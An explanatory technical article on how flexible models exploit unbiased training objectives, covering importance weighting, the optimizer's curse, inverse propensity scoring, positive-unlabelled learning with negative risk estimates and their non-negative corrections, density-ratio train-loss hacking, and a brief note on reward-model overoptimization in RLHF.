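# How flexible models exploit statistically unbiased training objectives

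## Why an unbiased estimate can mislead once a model is trained on it

A training objective is a number, calculated from data, that a learning algorithm raises or lowers by adjusting a model. The designer usually cares about how the model will do on cases outside the data, which may differ from the data in a known way. For example, a website has records of clicks only for the headlines it showed, a hospital has test results only for the patients its doctors chose to test, and a language model may be learning from text that an older version of it wrote. Statisticians have corrections for many such mismatches, and the corrected objectives are often *unbiased*, meaning that their average over all the datasets that chance could have produced equals the quantity the designer cares about.

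An unbiased estimate is guaranteed to be correct on average only if the model is fixed before anyone sees the data. Training searches a large set of candidate models and keeps one that scores well on a single dataset, so the guarantee no longer holds for that model. The size of the resulting error depends on how many different models the search can reach and how noisy the estimates are.

### Risk, estimators and policies

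A *loss* measures how badly a model did on one case, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's *risk* is its expected loss over the whole population. Nobody can observe the whole population, so people use an *estimator*, a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from data. The simplest estimator of the risk is the average loss on the training examples, called the *empirical risk*.

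An estimator's *bias* is the difference between its average over possible datasets and the true value. Its *variance* measures how much its estimates vary between datasets. A kitchen scale that reads a kilogram too high half the time and a kilogram too low the other half is unbiased, but every reading is wrong by a kilogram.

Many of the relevant models are *policies*. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An action might be the headline a news site shows or the next token (a word or piece of a word) a language model produces. A policy's *value* is the average reward it earns. Reward is the negative of loss, so an argument about the lowest estimated risk also applies to the highest estimated value.

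### Reweighting data from the wrong source

Suppose the data come from a distribution q while the designer cares about a distribution p. For any function f of a data point x, such as a loss,

E_p[f(x)] = Σ f(x) p(x) = Σ f(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · f(x)].

An average of f(x) over data from q, with each point multiplied by the *importance weight* w(x) = p(x)/q(x), has the same expectation as a plain average over data from p, because the q(x) in the weight cancels the q(x) in the expectation. When f is the loss of a classifier, the weighted empirical risk is an unbiased estimator of the risk on the target population, as Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*.

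Dividing by q(x) requires that q(x) is not zero. The exact condition, given in Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018), is that q must be positive wherever f(x)p(x) is not zero. The *overlap* condition, which requires q to be positive wherever p is positive, is safer because it covers every f. Where overlap fails, the data contain no points to weight up, so the estimate leaves out part of the sum, and collecting more data from the same source does not recover it.

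Suppose a site can show one of two headlines, A or B. The *logging policy*, which produced the data, shows A most of the time. The site's editors want to know how a new policy that favours B would perform.

| | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New policy's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Importance weight | 0.25 | 4 |
| True click rate (unknown to the editors) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

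The new policy's true value is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45 clicks per visitor. *Inverse propensity scoring* estimates this value from the log. It multiplies each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of the recorded action, divides by the logging policy's probability of that action (the *propensity*), and averages the results. For example, a log might have ten visitors. Eight saw A, and two of them clicked. Two saw B, and one of them clicked. The estimate is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 4)/10 = 0.45, which equals the true value.

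The estimate is right because the log was perfectly typical. If neither B visitor had clicked, the estimate would have been 0.05, and if both had, 0.85. If there had been three B visitors and all had clicked, it would have been 1.25, which is impossible for a click rate. The estimates average 0.45 across all possible logs, but the editors have only one log. *Non-Linear Counterfactual Aggregate Optimization* (2025) calls the method the "go-to" for this kind of estimation and adds that its variance can be large in practice.

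### What happens when a search picks the winner

Write R(h) for the true risk of a model h and R̂(h) for an unbiased estimate of it. Pick any model h′ from the set of candidates, without looking at the data. On every dataset, the lowest estimate in the set is no higher than R̂(h′), since h′ is itself a candidate. Now average both sides over datasets. By unbiasedness the right-hand side becomes R(h′). This works for every h′, including the truly best one, so

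E[min R̂(h)] ≤ min R(h).

The model that the search picks cannot have a true risk below min R(h), so its estimated risk is, on average, lower than its true risk. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, Van Hasselt (2013) proved that the highest of several unbiased estimates is likewise too high on average, unless the truly best options have the highest estimates with probability one. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper of that name by Smith and Winkler.

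Each model's estimate is still correct on average over all datasets. But training mostly picks a model on datasets where chance made its estimate too favourable, so the estimate is biased across the datasets where that model is picked.

Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and their estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The best-looking policy will look about 3.2 s better than it is. If each policy truly earns 0.45 clicks per visitor and s is 0.0375, as it is with a log of 1,000 visitors in the headline example, the winner will appear to earn about 0.57 clicks per visitor. The gap is smaller with fewer candidates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's calculations, which put it at 0.85 s for three options and 1.54 s for ten. Beyond 1,000 policies the gap grows slowly, reaching only about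 4.9 s for a million.

Those figures assume normal errors. Importance-weighted estimates are often skewed, with rare and very large values, and then the gap can be bigger. Van Hasselt quotes an upper limit that holds for any distribution, which is almost 32 s for 1,000 estimates of equal variance. The gap is smaller when one option is far better than the rest, because the search will usually find that option and its estimate will have little bias. It is also smaller when the estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the search selects it. The selected estimate is too high only half the time if the errors move together, so there is no overestimate on average. Policies scored on the same log share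 some of their errors, so choosing among 1,000 similar policies produces a smaller gap than choosing among 1,000 with independent errors.

This isn't necessarily harmful, beyond the disappointment. In the example with equal policies, the search loses nothing because all the choices were equally good. In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman makes the general point that a decision may be perfectly sensible even when the naive estimate of its payoff is too optimistic.

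The harm starts when some candidate policies have noisier estimates than others. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, compare a policy close to the logging policy, whose estimate has low variance, with one that favours actions the logging policy seldom tried, whose estimate has high variance. Suppose one policy truly earns 0.50 and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.01, while a thousand others truly earn 0.40 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 and independent errors. The highest estimate among the thousand will be roughly 0.56, so the search will almost always choose a worse policy. This is why Swaminathan and Joachims reject simply choosing the policy that minimises the unbiased estimate of risk.

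People in the field say that a model or an optimiser *exploits* such errors. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, describes optimisation that can "systematically exploit" a model's prediction errors. The word doesn't imply intent, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will keep errors that raise the score.

Scoring a policy on fresh data solves part of the problem. If an analyst trains the policy on one half of the log and scores it on the other, the policy does not depend on the data used to score it, so the unbiasedness guarantee applies again. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes this point about estimates built on known propensities. Splitting the log does not improve the training, however, because noise in the first half still influences which policy is chosen.

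An unbiased estimate of each candidate's performance does not give an unbiased estimate of how good the *best* candidate is. Van Hasselt explains that no estimator does for most problems of interest, and that cross-validation (rotating which part of the data is held out) tends to underestimate how good the best candidate is. He cites an experiment by Varma and Simon on a classifier whose true error was 50%. Taking the lowest estimated error over various settings gave 41.7%. Nested cross-validation, which chooses the setting on one part of the data and scores it on another, gave 54.2%.

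### Why small model classes are safe and flexible ones are not

Learning theory's standard answer to the selection problem is to require more than unbiasedness. The estimates for all the candidates must be close to their true risks at the same time, a condition called uniform convergence. The estimate is then accurate for whichever candidate the search picks.

For one fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the empirical risk over n examples differs from the true risk by more than ε at 2·exp(−2nε²). For a set of N models, the probability that any of them has a gap that large is at most N times this bound. Setting the larger bound equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's empirical risk is within √(log(2N/δ)/(2n)) of its true risk. This margin depends on N only through its logarithm, so it grows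 slowly as models are added. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is 0.014 for a single model and 0.023 for a thousand.

A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. The same formula then gives a margin of about 23.5, which rules nothing out because the loss cannot exceed 1. Uniform convergence therefore no longer gives the designer a guarantee, though the network may still do well on new data, as large networks often do, for reasons that a count of settings doesn't capture.

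A *flexible* model is one with enough capacity to fit each training example separately. In the headline example, suppose the policy can recognise each visitor in the log and nothing about a visitor predicts their clicks. The highest-scoring policy shows every visitor who clicked the same headline again, with probability 1. Each click on A then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each click on B counts 1/0.2 = 5. The estimated value is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.75 on average, although no policy has a true value above 0.5. This average stays the same however long the log is, because the policy can also fit the noise from each new visitor.

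### How uneven weights raise the variance

Importance weights make the selection problem worse because they add noise. The amount of noise depends on their second moment, the average of w² over the data source q. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) starts from the facts that the weights average 1, their second moment is d₂ = Σ p(x)²/q(x), and their variance is therefore d₂ − 1. The second moment equals 1 when p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. In the headline example, d₂ is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, and the rare weight of 4 contributes 3.2 of that.

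If no weight exceeds a limit M, then for one fixed model h and n examples, with probability 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2M·log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2·d₂·log(1/δ)/n).

For a finite set of N models, log N is added to log(1/δ) in both terms. The largest weight appears only in the term that shrinks quickly, as 1/n, so with plenty of data d₂ determines the error. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that this dependence on d₂ is not an artefact of the proof technique. Under mild conditions, if the class contains a model that is always wrong, then with at least a fixed positive probability some model's estimate is off by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)).

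Often there is no limit M. Shalizi (2012), in his notes on the paper, gives the example of two bell curves of the same width whose centres are 0.05 apart. By any reasonable standard they are nearly the same distribution, yet the weight grows without end in the far tail. The huge weights occur where there is almost never any data, and d₂ is only 1.0025. For such cases Cortes and colleagues prove that, if d₂ is finite, with probability 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

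R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2^(5/4) · √d₂ · [(k·log(2en/k) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8).

Here k is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The exponent is 3/8 rather than the usual 1/2, so halving the margin takes more than six times as much data rather than four times as much. The guarantee is weak even with a modest k of 10. With d₂ = 3.25 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.73 at 10,000 examples and 0.15 at a million. When k is comparable to n, as for a model that can fit every example, the margin exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

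When d₂ is infinite, even this is unavailable, and importance weighting can fail in practice. Cortes and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on points from one mixture of bell curves and tested it on another. When the training curves were 0.75 times as wide as the target curves, d₂ was finite and the importance-weighted classifier learned well. At 0.3 times as wide, d₂ was infinite, and the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points, because a few extreme points carried most of the weight and determined which classifier was chosen.

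In the setting Cortes and colleagues study, the target distribution is fixed, so every candidate model is evaluated with the same weights. In policy learning with inverse propensity scoring, the new policy's probabilities are in the numerator of the weights, so each candidate has its own weights and its own second moment. The search can therefore move towards policies whose estimates are noisy, or lower the estimated risk by changing the sum of the weights (*propensity overfitting*).

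A common check on uneven weights is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². Of the ten visitors in the log, eight have a weight of 0.25 and two have a weight of 4. The weights sum to 10 and their squares to 32.5, so the effective sample size is 100/32.5, or about 3.1. Owen describes a simulation of project delays in which 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of only 4.9, with a single draw holding 43% of the weight.

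Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the approximations behind the effective sample size and find that it can never fall below 1, even when the true variance is infinite, and that it doesn't depend on the function being averaged. It also applies to the *self-normalised* estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of examples, so it can overstate the precision of plain inverse propensity scoring. In the headline example, the effective sample size is 3.1, but plain inverse propensity scoring on the ten logged visitors is only about as precise as running the new policy on 1.8 visitors.

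### Policy gradients and RLHF

Much of the current interest in these problems comes from the training of language models. In *policy-gradient* training, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. The *advantage* of a response is how much better it scored than a baseline, such as the average for the same prompt. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. On average, this is the direction in which expected reward increases fastest, provided the current model wrote the responses. Because generating text is slow, developers usually take several steps on each batch. After the first step the data are *off-policy*, meaning that an older version of the model produced them, and the algorithm corrects for this with an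 importance ratio between the new and old probabilities. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and the language model trains on those scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The reward model is itself an estimate from limited data, so selecting for high scores also favors responses that it overrates. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), in a survey of such cases, notes that when a system draws many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the score continues to rise with the number of draws while the true reward peaks and then falls.

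## Losses that can fall below zero

Importance weights are never negative, so a weighted average of nonnegative losses may be noisy but cannot fall below zero. Many other unbiased estimators subtract one average from another and can go negative. If a model is flexible enough to raise the subtracted average without also raising the first, its estimated risk keeps falling while its true risk rises.

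Such estimators come from *risk rewriting*. The formula for the true risk contains a term that the designer cannot estimate from the data, because one kind of example is missing. The designer replaces that term with an equal expression, usually a difference, whose parts can be estimated from the data. Corrections for randomly flipped labels, including those for the preference data in RLHF, work in much the same way.

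### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier on a sample of positives and an unlabelled sample of the whole population. For example, hospital records might list some patients with a confirmed disease and many more whom nobody tested. The method has traditionally been used for retrieval and outlier detection, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses it to adapt language models to individual users.

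Let π be the share of positives in the population, called the *class prior*, which the method takes as known. Let R_p⁺ be the expected loss on positives when "positive" counts as the right answer, and R_n⁻ the expected loss on negatives when "negative" does. The true risk is

R = π·R_p⁺ + (1 − π)·R_n⁻.

Without labelled negatives, nothing estimates R_n⁻ directly. But the unlabelled sample is a mixture of positives and negatives in the proportions π and 1 − π. If the designer treats every unlabelled example as a negative, the expected loss is

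R_u⁻ = π·R_p⁻ + (1 − π)·R_n⁻,

where R_p⁻ is the expected loss on positives that count, wrongly, as negatives. The labelled positives provide an estimate of R_p⁻, so the designer can subtract it: (1 − π)·R_n⁻ = R_u⁻ − π·R_p⁻. Putting this into the first formula gives

R = π·R_p⁺ + R_u⁻ − π·R_p⁻.

Replacing each of the three terms with its sample average (marked with a hat) gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed model. The subtracted term cancels the loss that the unlabelled positives incur when they are treated as negatives.

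This works only if the unlabelled examples are a random sample of the population. People often collect one dataset, label some of its positives and use the rest as the unlabelled examples. If half the population is positive and half the positives get labels, only a third of the remaining examples are positive. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) derives the resulting bias, which in this example is −(R_p⁻ − R_n⁻)/6. The estimate is too low for any classifier that tends to score positives higher than negatives, even before a search begins.

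### How the estimate collapses

The logistic loss is a standard choice for training classifiers. For an example with score s, it is ln(1 + e^(−s)) if the example is positive and ln(1 + e^s) if it is negative. The first minus the second is −s. The two terms for the labelled positives therefore add up to −π times their average score, so raising those scores lowers the estimate however high they already are.

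In a simple model, the unlabelled examples limit this, because raising the scores of the labelled positives also raises the scores of similar unlabelled positives, which increases R̂_u⁻. A flexible model can raise the score of each labelled example individually without changing the scores of the others.

Suppose half the population is positive, and a network gives +t to every labelled positive and −t to every unlabelled example. Its estimated risk is

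½·ln(1 + e^(−t)) + ln(1 + e^(−t)) − ½·ln(1 + e^t) = −t/2 + ln(1 + e^(−t)).

At t = 10 the estimate is about −5, although the true risk is never negative. If the network also gives −10 to every new case, it misses all the positives and its true risk is about +5. Increasing t lowers the estimate further and raises the true risk. Any search over unbiased estimates tends to pick one that is too low, but here the subtraction also removes the lower bound of zero that would have limited the error.

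With a bounded loss, the estimate again has a lower limit, but that limit is below zero. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^s) for a positive example, always lies between 0 and 1. With this loss, the same memorising network can bring the estimate down to −π, which is −½ here.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, using the sigmoid loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, given 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. A linear model learned from the unbiased estimate without trouble. But when they trained a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, its training risk went below zero and kept falling, while its risk on test digits rose.

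A network of the same kind, trained in the ordinary way on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, served as a comparison. The positive-unlabelled network had the lower test risk at first, which fits an earlier theoretical result. For models of limited complexity, positive-unlabelled learning has the tighter error bound if π/√n_p + 1/√n_u is less than (1 − π)/√n_n, where n_p, n_u and n_n are the numbers of positive, unlabelled and negative examples. The condition holds here, since the two sides are 0.054 and 0.071. But the network was too flexible for the result to apply, and by the end of training it had the higher test risk.

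### The non-negative correction

In the population, R_u⁻ − π·R_p⁻ equals (1 − π)·R_n⁻ and cannot be negative. When its estimate is negative, Kiryo and colleagues replace it with zero:

π·R̂_p⁺ + max(0, R̂_u⁻ − π·R̂_p⁻).

Networks usually train on small batches of data, so the algorithm checks the difference R̂_u⁻ − π·R̂_p⁻ in each batch. If the difference is at least −β, where β is a tolerance, the algorithm takes a normal step to lower the unbiased estimate. Otherwise it ignores R̂_p⁺ for that batch and reverses the gradient to raise the difference, scaling the step by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The experiments used β = 0 and γ = 1.

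For the memorising network at t = 10, the difference is about −5, which the formula replaces with 0, and π·R̂_p⁺ is also close to 0. Its corrected risk is therefore almost 0, the same as that of a perfect classifier. The maximum prevents a more negative difference from lowering the risk further, whereas the reversed steps also push the difference back up towards 0.

On MNIST, the corrected network's training risk levelled off, and its final test risk was the lowest of the three. Kiryo and colleagues then trained deeper networks on MNIST, 20News (newsgroup posts), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and epsilon (numerical data). Each run used 1,000 labelled positives, and the whole training set as unlabelled data. Over ten random samples, the unbiased estimate overfitted on all four datasets and the correction fixed this. The corrected networks also matched ordinary classifiers trained on 1,000 positives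 and roughly 250 to 560 labelled negatives on 20News, and beat them on the other three datasets.

### How much bias the correction adds

The correction can only raise the estimate, so it introduces an upward bias. For a fixed model this bias is usually tiny. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and L and that the negative-class part of the true risk, (1 − π)·R_n⁻, is at least some α above zero. Then the probability that the estimated difference is negative is at most

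Δ = exp(−2(α/L)² / (π²/n_p + 1/n_u)),

and the bias is at most L·π·Δ, which falls exponentially as the samples grow. (Kiryo and colleagues put the condition on R_n⁻ alone, but the inequality needs the factor 1 − π.) With the sample sizes of the MNIST demonstration and an α of 0.1, the bias is at most 0.0002. With an α of 0.01 the limit is 0.46, which is of little use for a loss between 0 and 1.

The guarantee is weakest for models that have low loss on negatives, because their α is small. It is weaker still for a model selected by training, because the theorem then needs a single α that works for every model in the class, and the class will normally include one that confidently classifies everything as negative. If scores can go down to −10, that model's sigmoid loss on negatives is about 0.000045, so α is at most 0.000023 when half the population is positive. Even with unlimited unlabelled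 data, it would take about 240 million labelled positives to bring Δ down to 0.37. For a loss that reaches exactly zero on confident correct answers, such as the ramp loss, there may be no positive α that works.

The theorem also contains terms for the complexity of the model class, and these do not shrink with more data if the class can fit anything. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the very flexible networks that most need the correction, so the evidence for correcting them comes from experiments.

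The method also needs the class prior π, which people usually have to estimate. Kiryo and colleagues tested their algorithm with values from 0.8 to 1.2 times the true one. On MNIST every error hurt, and understating π hurt more than overstating it. But the best results on epsilon and the newsgroup posts came from 1.1 times the true value, and on CIFAR-10 from 1.2 times. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a larger π increases the subtracted term, so the correction acts more often. The wrong value biases the estimate, but it also moves training further from the unbiased objective, which had led to overfitting on all these datasets.

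### Learning from unlabelled sets

A classifier can even learn without any labelled examples, provided it has two unlabelled sets with different, known shares of positives. Nan Lu and three co-authors published an unbiased estimator for this case in 2019. If the shares are θ in set 1 and θ′ in set 2, the risk is

R = a·R₁⁺ − b·R₁⁻ − c·R₂⁺ + d·R₂⁻,

where R₁⁺ is the expected loss if every member of set 1 counts as positive, R₁⁻ the loss if every member counts as negative, and likewise for set 2. The coefficients are a = (1 − θ′)π/(θ − θ′), b = θ′(1 − π)/(θ − θ′), c = (1 − θ)π/(θ − θ′) and d = θ(1 − π)/(θ − θ′).

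Every coefficient has θ − θ′ in the denominator, so the weights on the subtracted terms grow as the two sets become more alike. When π is ½, b and c are both 1/6 for shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and both 1 for shares of 0.6 and 0.4. A network that outputs +10 for every example in set 1 and −10 for every example in set 2 has an estimated risk of about −3.3 with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and about −20 with shares of 0.6 and 0.4.

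Experiments show the same pattern. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, used the unbiased estimator to train a five-layer network on even and odd MNIST digits. Its final accuracy was 78% for shares of 0.8 and 0.2. For shares of 0.6 and 0.4, accuracy reached about 91% during training but fell to 53% by the end, hardly better than guessing. A linear model reached 90% and 87% on the same two tasks.

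Lu and colleagues found that severe overfitting tended to begin around when the estimated risk went negative, and conjectured that the two are causally linked. Dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (penalising large parameters), two standard ways of restraining a network, did not solve the problem. *Learning from M-Tuple Dominant Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy drops once the training loss is negative and that more weight decay does not help.

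With more classes, there are more terms to subtract. *Multi-class Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets with Partial Risk Regularization* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used ten unlabelled sets of MNIST digits and computed the coefficients by inverting the table of class shares. In an easier setting, each set was 55% one digit and 5% each of the others. In a harder one, the shares were 19% and 9%. If all ten digits are equally common, the negative coefficients add up to −0.9 in the easier setting and −8.1 in the harder one. The network trained on the unbiased estimate had an error of 31% in the easier setting and 83% in the harder one, compared with 90% for random guessing.

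Other kinds of partial label produce the same subtraction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) derive it in *A Unified Empirical Risk Minimization Framework for Flexible N-Tuples Weak Supervision* for groups of examples where only a fact about the group is known, such as that at least one member is positive. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026), annotators say only whether the right label is in a given subset, and negative risks arise from a weighted difference between the average for "yes" answers and the average for "no" answers.

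### Train-loss hacking in density-ratio estimation

When nobody knows the distributions p and q behind two samples, the importance weights themselves need estimating. *Density-ratio estimation* fits a model r(x) to the ratio p(x)/q(x). A natural goal is to minimise half the average squared error under q, which expands to

½·E_q[(r − p/q)²] = ½·E_q[r²] − E_q[r·p/q] + a constant.

The middle term contains the unknown ratio, but reweighting from q to p turns it into E_p[r], which can be estimated from the sample from p. The training objective is therefore ½·Ê_q[r²] − Ê_p[r], which again has a negative term. A flexible model can push this objective down without limit by setting r to zero at every point in the sample from q and raising it indefinitely at every point in the sample from p.

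Kato and Teshima (2021), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this *train-loss hacking*. Capping the output at some value B does not prevent it, because the model then outputs B at every point from p and zero at every point from q, which gives an objective of −B. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a capped network still failed.

Their own correction assumes that the true ratio has a finite upper limit and chooses a constant C smaller than 1 divided by that limit. Then q(x) − C·p(x) is never negative, and neither is ½·E_q[r²] − (C/2)·E_p[r²]. They separate out this part and replace its estimate with zero when it is negative:

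Ê_p[(C/2)·r² − r] + max(0, ½·Ê_q[r²] − (C/2)·Ê_p[r²]).

The corrected objective cannot go below −1/(2C), but a model that outputs 1/C on the sample from p and zero on the sample from q reaches that bound. The objective therefore still has a memorising minimiser, as in positive-unlabelled learning. Kato and Teshima recommend reversed gradient steps in practice but obtained similar results without them, so much of the benefit may come from the path training takes rather than from a better minimum.

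An accuracy test used 1,000 points from each of two bell-shaped distributions whose centres were one unit apart. In 50 dimensions, the mean squared error was 8.7 for an uncorrected network and 1.6 for a corrected one with the best choice of C. An older, much less flexible kernel method achieved 1.8. In 100 dimensions, the worst choice of C gave an error of 11.6, compared with 4.8 for no correction. The ratio of two such distributions has no upper limit, which violates the method's assumption, but the correction still helped when C was chosen well.

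Another option is an objective that is bounded below by design. *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation* (Kitazawa, 2024) proposes one and reports stable training, but no significant gain in accuracy over a common loss that has no lower bound, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A lower bound stops the objective from diverging, but Kato and Teshima's analysis helps to explain why this may not be enough. The logistic-regression loss for density ratios is also bounded below, yet a network can still push it towards its bound by memorising the sample from p and sending r towards infinity there.

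### Comparing the corrections

The corrections differ in how they treat z, a part of the estimate that should be non-negative, when it falls below zero. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each correction to the memorising network from the positive-unlabelled example, where z is about −5 and the true risk is about +5.

| Correction | Replacement for z when z < 0 | Effect of the next step | Objective for the memorising network |
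|---|---|---|---|
| None | z | Lowers z further | −5 |
| Rectifying | 0 | Ignores z | 0 |
| Absolute value | −z | Raises z | 5 |
| Leaky, with slope λ ≤ 0 | λz | Raises z with weight \|λ\| | 5·\|λ\| |
| Squared penalty | z + z² | Raises z if it is below −½ | 20 |

Lu and colleagues object that rectifying discards batches in which z is negative, although they still contain information. Their *leaky* correction keeps these batches and multiplies z by an adjustable slope when it is negative. A slope of 0 is equivalent to rectifying, and −1 to taking the absolute value.

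Their results support the objection only in part. On MNIST with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the three corrections hardly differed, all reaching about 95%. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, accuracy was 78.5% for the absolute value, 88.1% for rectifying and 90.3% for the leaky version. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, with 71.5%, 76.8% and 78.3%. Using the discarded data at full weight was therefore worse than ignoring them, and the leaky version's gain over rectifying depended on choosing the slope well. On the same CIFAR-10 task, a plain linear model with no correction reached 76.3%, only two points below a 32-layer network with the best correction.

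Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, raise a different objection, that all these functions make an unbiased estimate biased. Their classifiers must recognise classes missing from the labelled data, and the rewritten risk again contains a subtraction. They leave the estimate unchanged and add a penalty A·(−z)^k when z is negative. But the network trains on the sum of the estimate and the penalty, and that sum is biased whenever the penalty can be active. With k = 1, adding the penalty is the same as rectifying if A = 1 and the same as taking the absolute value if A = 2. The objective can still fall without limit if k is below 1, or if k is 1 and A is below 1.

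None of these functions identifies which unlabelled examples are positive. In the positive-unlabelled example, a network could give scores of +t to the labelled positives and an arbitrary half of the unlabelled examples, and −t to the other half. Then R̂_u⁻ is slightly larger than π·R̂_p⁻, so z is positive and no correction applies, yet the estimated risk is almost zero. Whether the trained network gives +t to the correct half depends on its tendency to give similar examples similar scores.

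Extra information about the classes can help more than a different correction function. Tang and colleagues consider the loss on an unlabelled set when every member is labelled as the same class. If that class makes up 19% of the set, a perfect classifier should disagree with 81% of these labels. Their *partial risk regularisation* keeps each of these losses near its known target. In the harder MNIST setting, it cut the error to 5.8%, compared with 53.2% for the absolute value. The absolute value also did worse than stopping training when the estimated risk first went negative, which gave 21.0%. In the harder CIFAR-10 setting, partial risk regularisation did only slightly better than early stopping, with an error of 69.2% against 70.0%.

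Recent work mostly keeps the older corrections. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) uses rectification, and *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) allows any non-negative correction, such as the absolute value. The latter proves that the corrected estimate is biased but consistent, meaning that it approaches the true risk as the data grow. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops a new non-negative estimator for cases where one class is rare and some positives are hard to separate from negatives. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) calls the existing fixes "ad-hoc truncation" and replaces them with a surrogate risk designed to tolerate moderate errors in the class prior.

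Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ESA*, argue that preventing negative risk is not enough, because a network can still misclassify examples near the decision boundary while the total risk stays above zero. Their method, for data with several positive classes, drops training examples whose loss is below a threshold. For a labelled positive, this loss is the loss for its true class minus the loss for the negative class, a difference that a memorising network can lower without limit. The threshold therefore sets a lower limit on each example's contribution rather than on the total. On one task with Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the method reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the best earlier method they tested.

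## Lowering the estimated risk by changing the sum of the weights

Under inverse propensity scoring, a flexible policy can push its estimated risk far below any possible true risk by making the importance weights larger or smaller across the whole log, even if its actions don't improve.

### Learning from logged decisions

Search engines, recommender systems and advertising platforms keep records of their decisions. Each record contains the context x (such as a user and a web page), the action y that the logging policy took, the loss δ that followed, and the propensity p. The log contains no losses for actions the system didn't take. Researchers call such data *bandit feedback*, after the problem of a gambler who learns only about the slot machines he plays.

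For a policy h and a log of n records, the inverse propensity estimate of the risk is

R̂(h) = (1/n) · Σ δᵢ·wᵢ, where wᵢ = h(yᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ.

A designer could give a click a loss of −1 and a missing click a loss of 0, or give a click 0 and a missing click 1. The second choice adds 1 to every loss, which doesn't change which policy is truly best. In ordinary supervised learning, it doesn't change which model has the lowest empirical risk either, but with inverse propensity scoring it can completely change the learned policy.

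### Copying the log and avoiding it

*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) gives an example in which the inputs and actions are both the whole numbers from 1 to k. The loss is −2 if the action equals the input and −1 otherwise. All inputs are equally likely, and the logging policy picks actions uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/k. The best policy returns the input and has a true risk of −2.

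Suppose k is 1,000 and the log has ten records. There is about a 96% chance that the ten inputs are all different, in which case some policy repeats the logged action for each of them. Each of its weights is 1,000 and each loss is −1 or −2, so its estimated risk is at most −1,000 (at most −k in general). Its true risk on those ten inputs is only about −1, because the logged actions were random.

The best policy has a weight of zero on every record where the logging policy missed the right answer. In 99% of logs, the logging policy missed it in all ten records, so the best policy's estimated risk is 0. In nearly all the other logs, the logging policy found the right answer once, and the estimate is −200. The estimate averages −2 over all logs, as unbiasedness requires, but the learner chooses the copying policy whether the estimate is 0 or −200.

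More data reduces the problem only slowly. If the log contains l different inputs, copying one logged action for each input gives an estimated risk of −k·l/n or lower. This bound is still −10 with 100,000 records. In supervised learning, the estimate could never fall below −2, the lowest possible loss.

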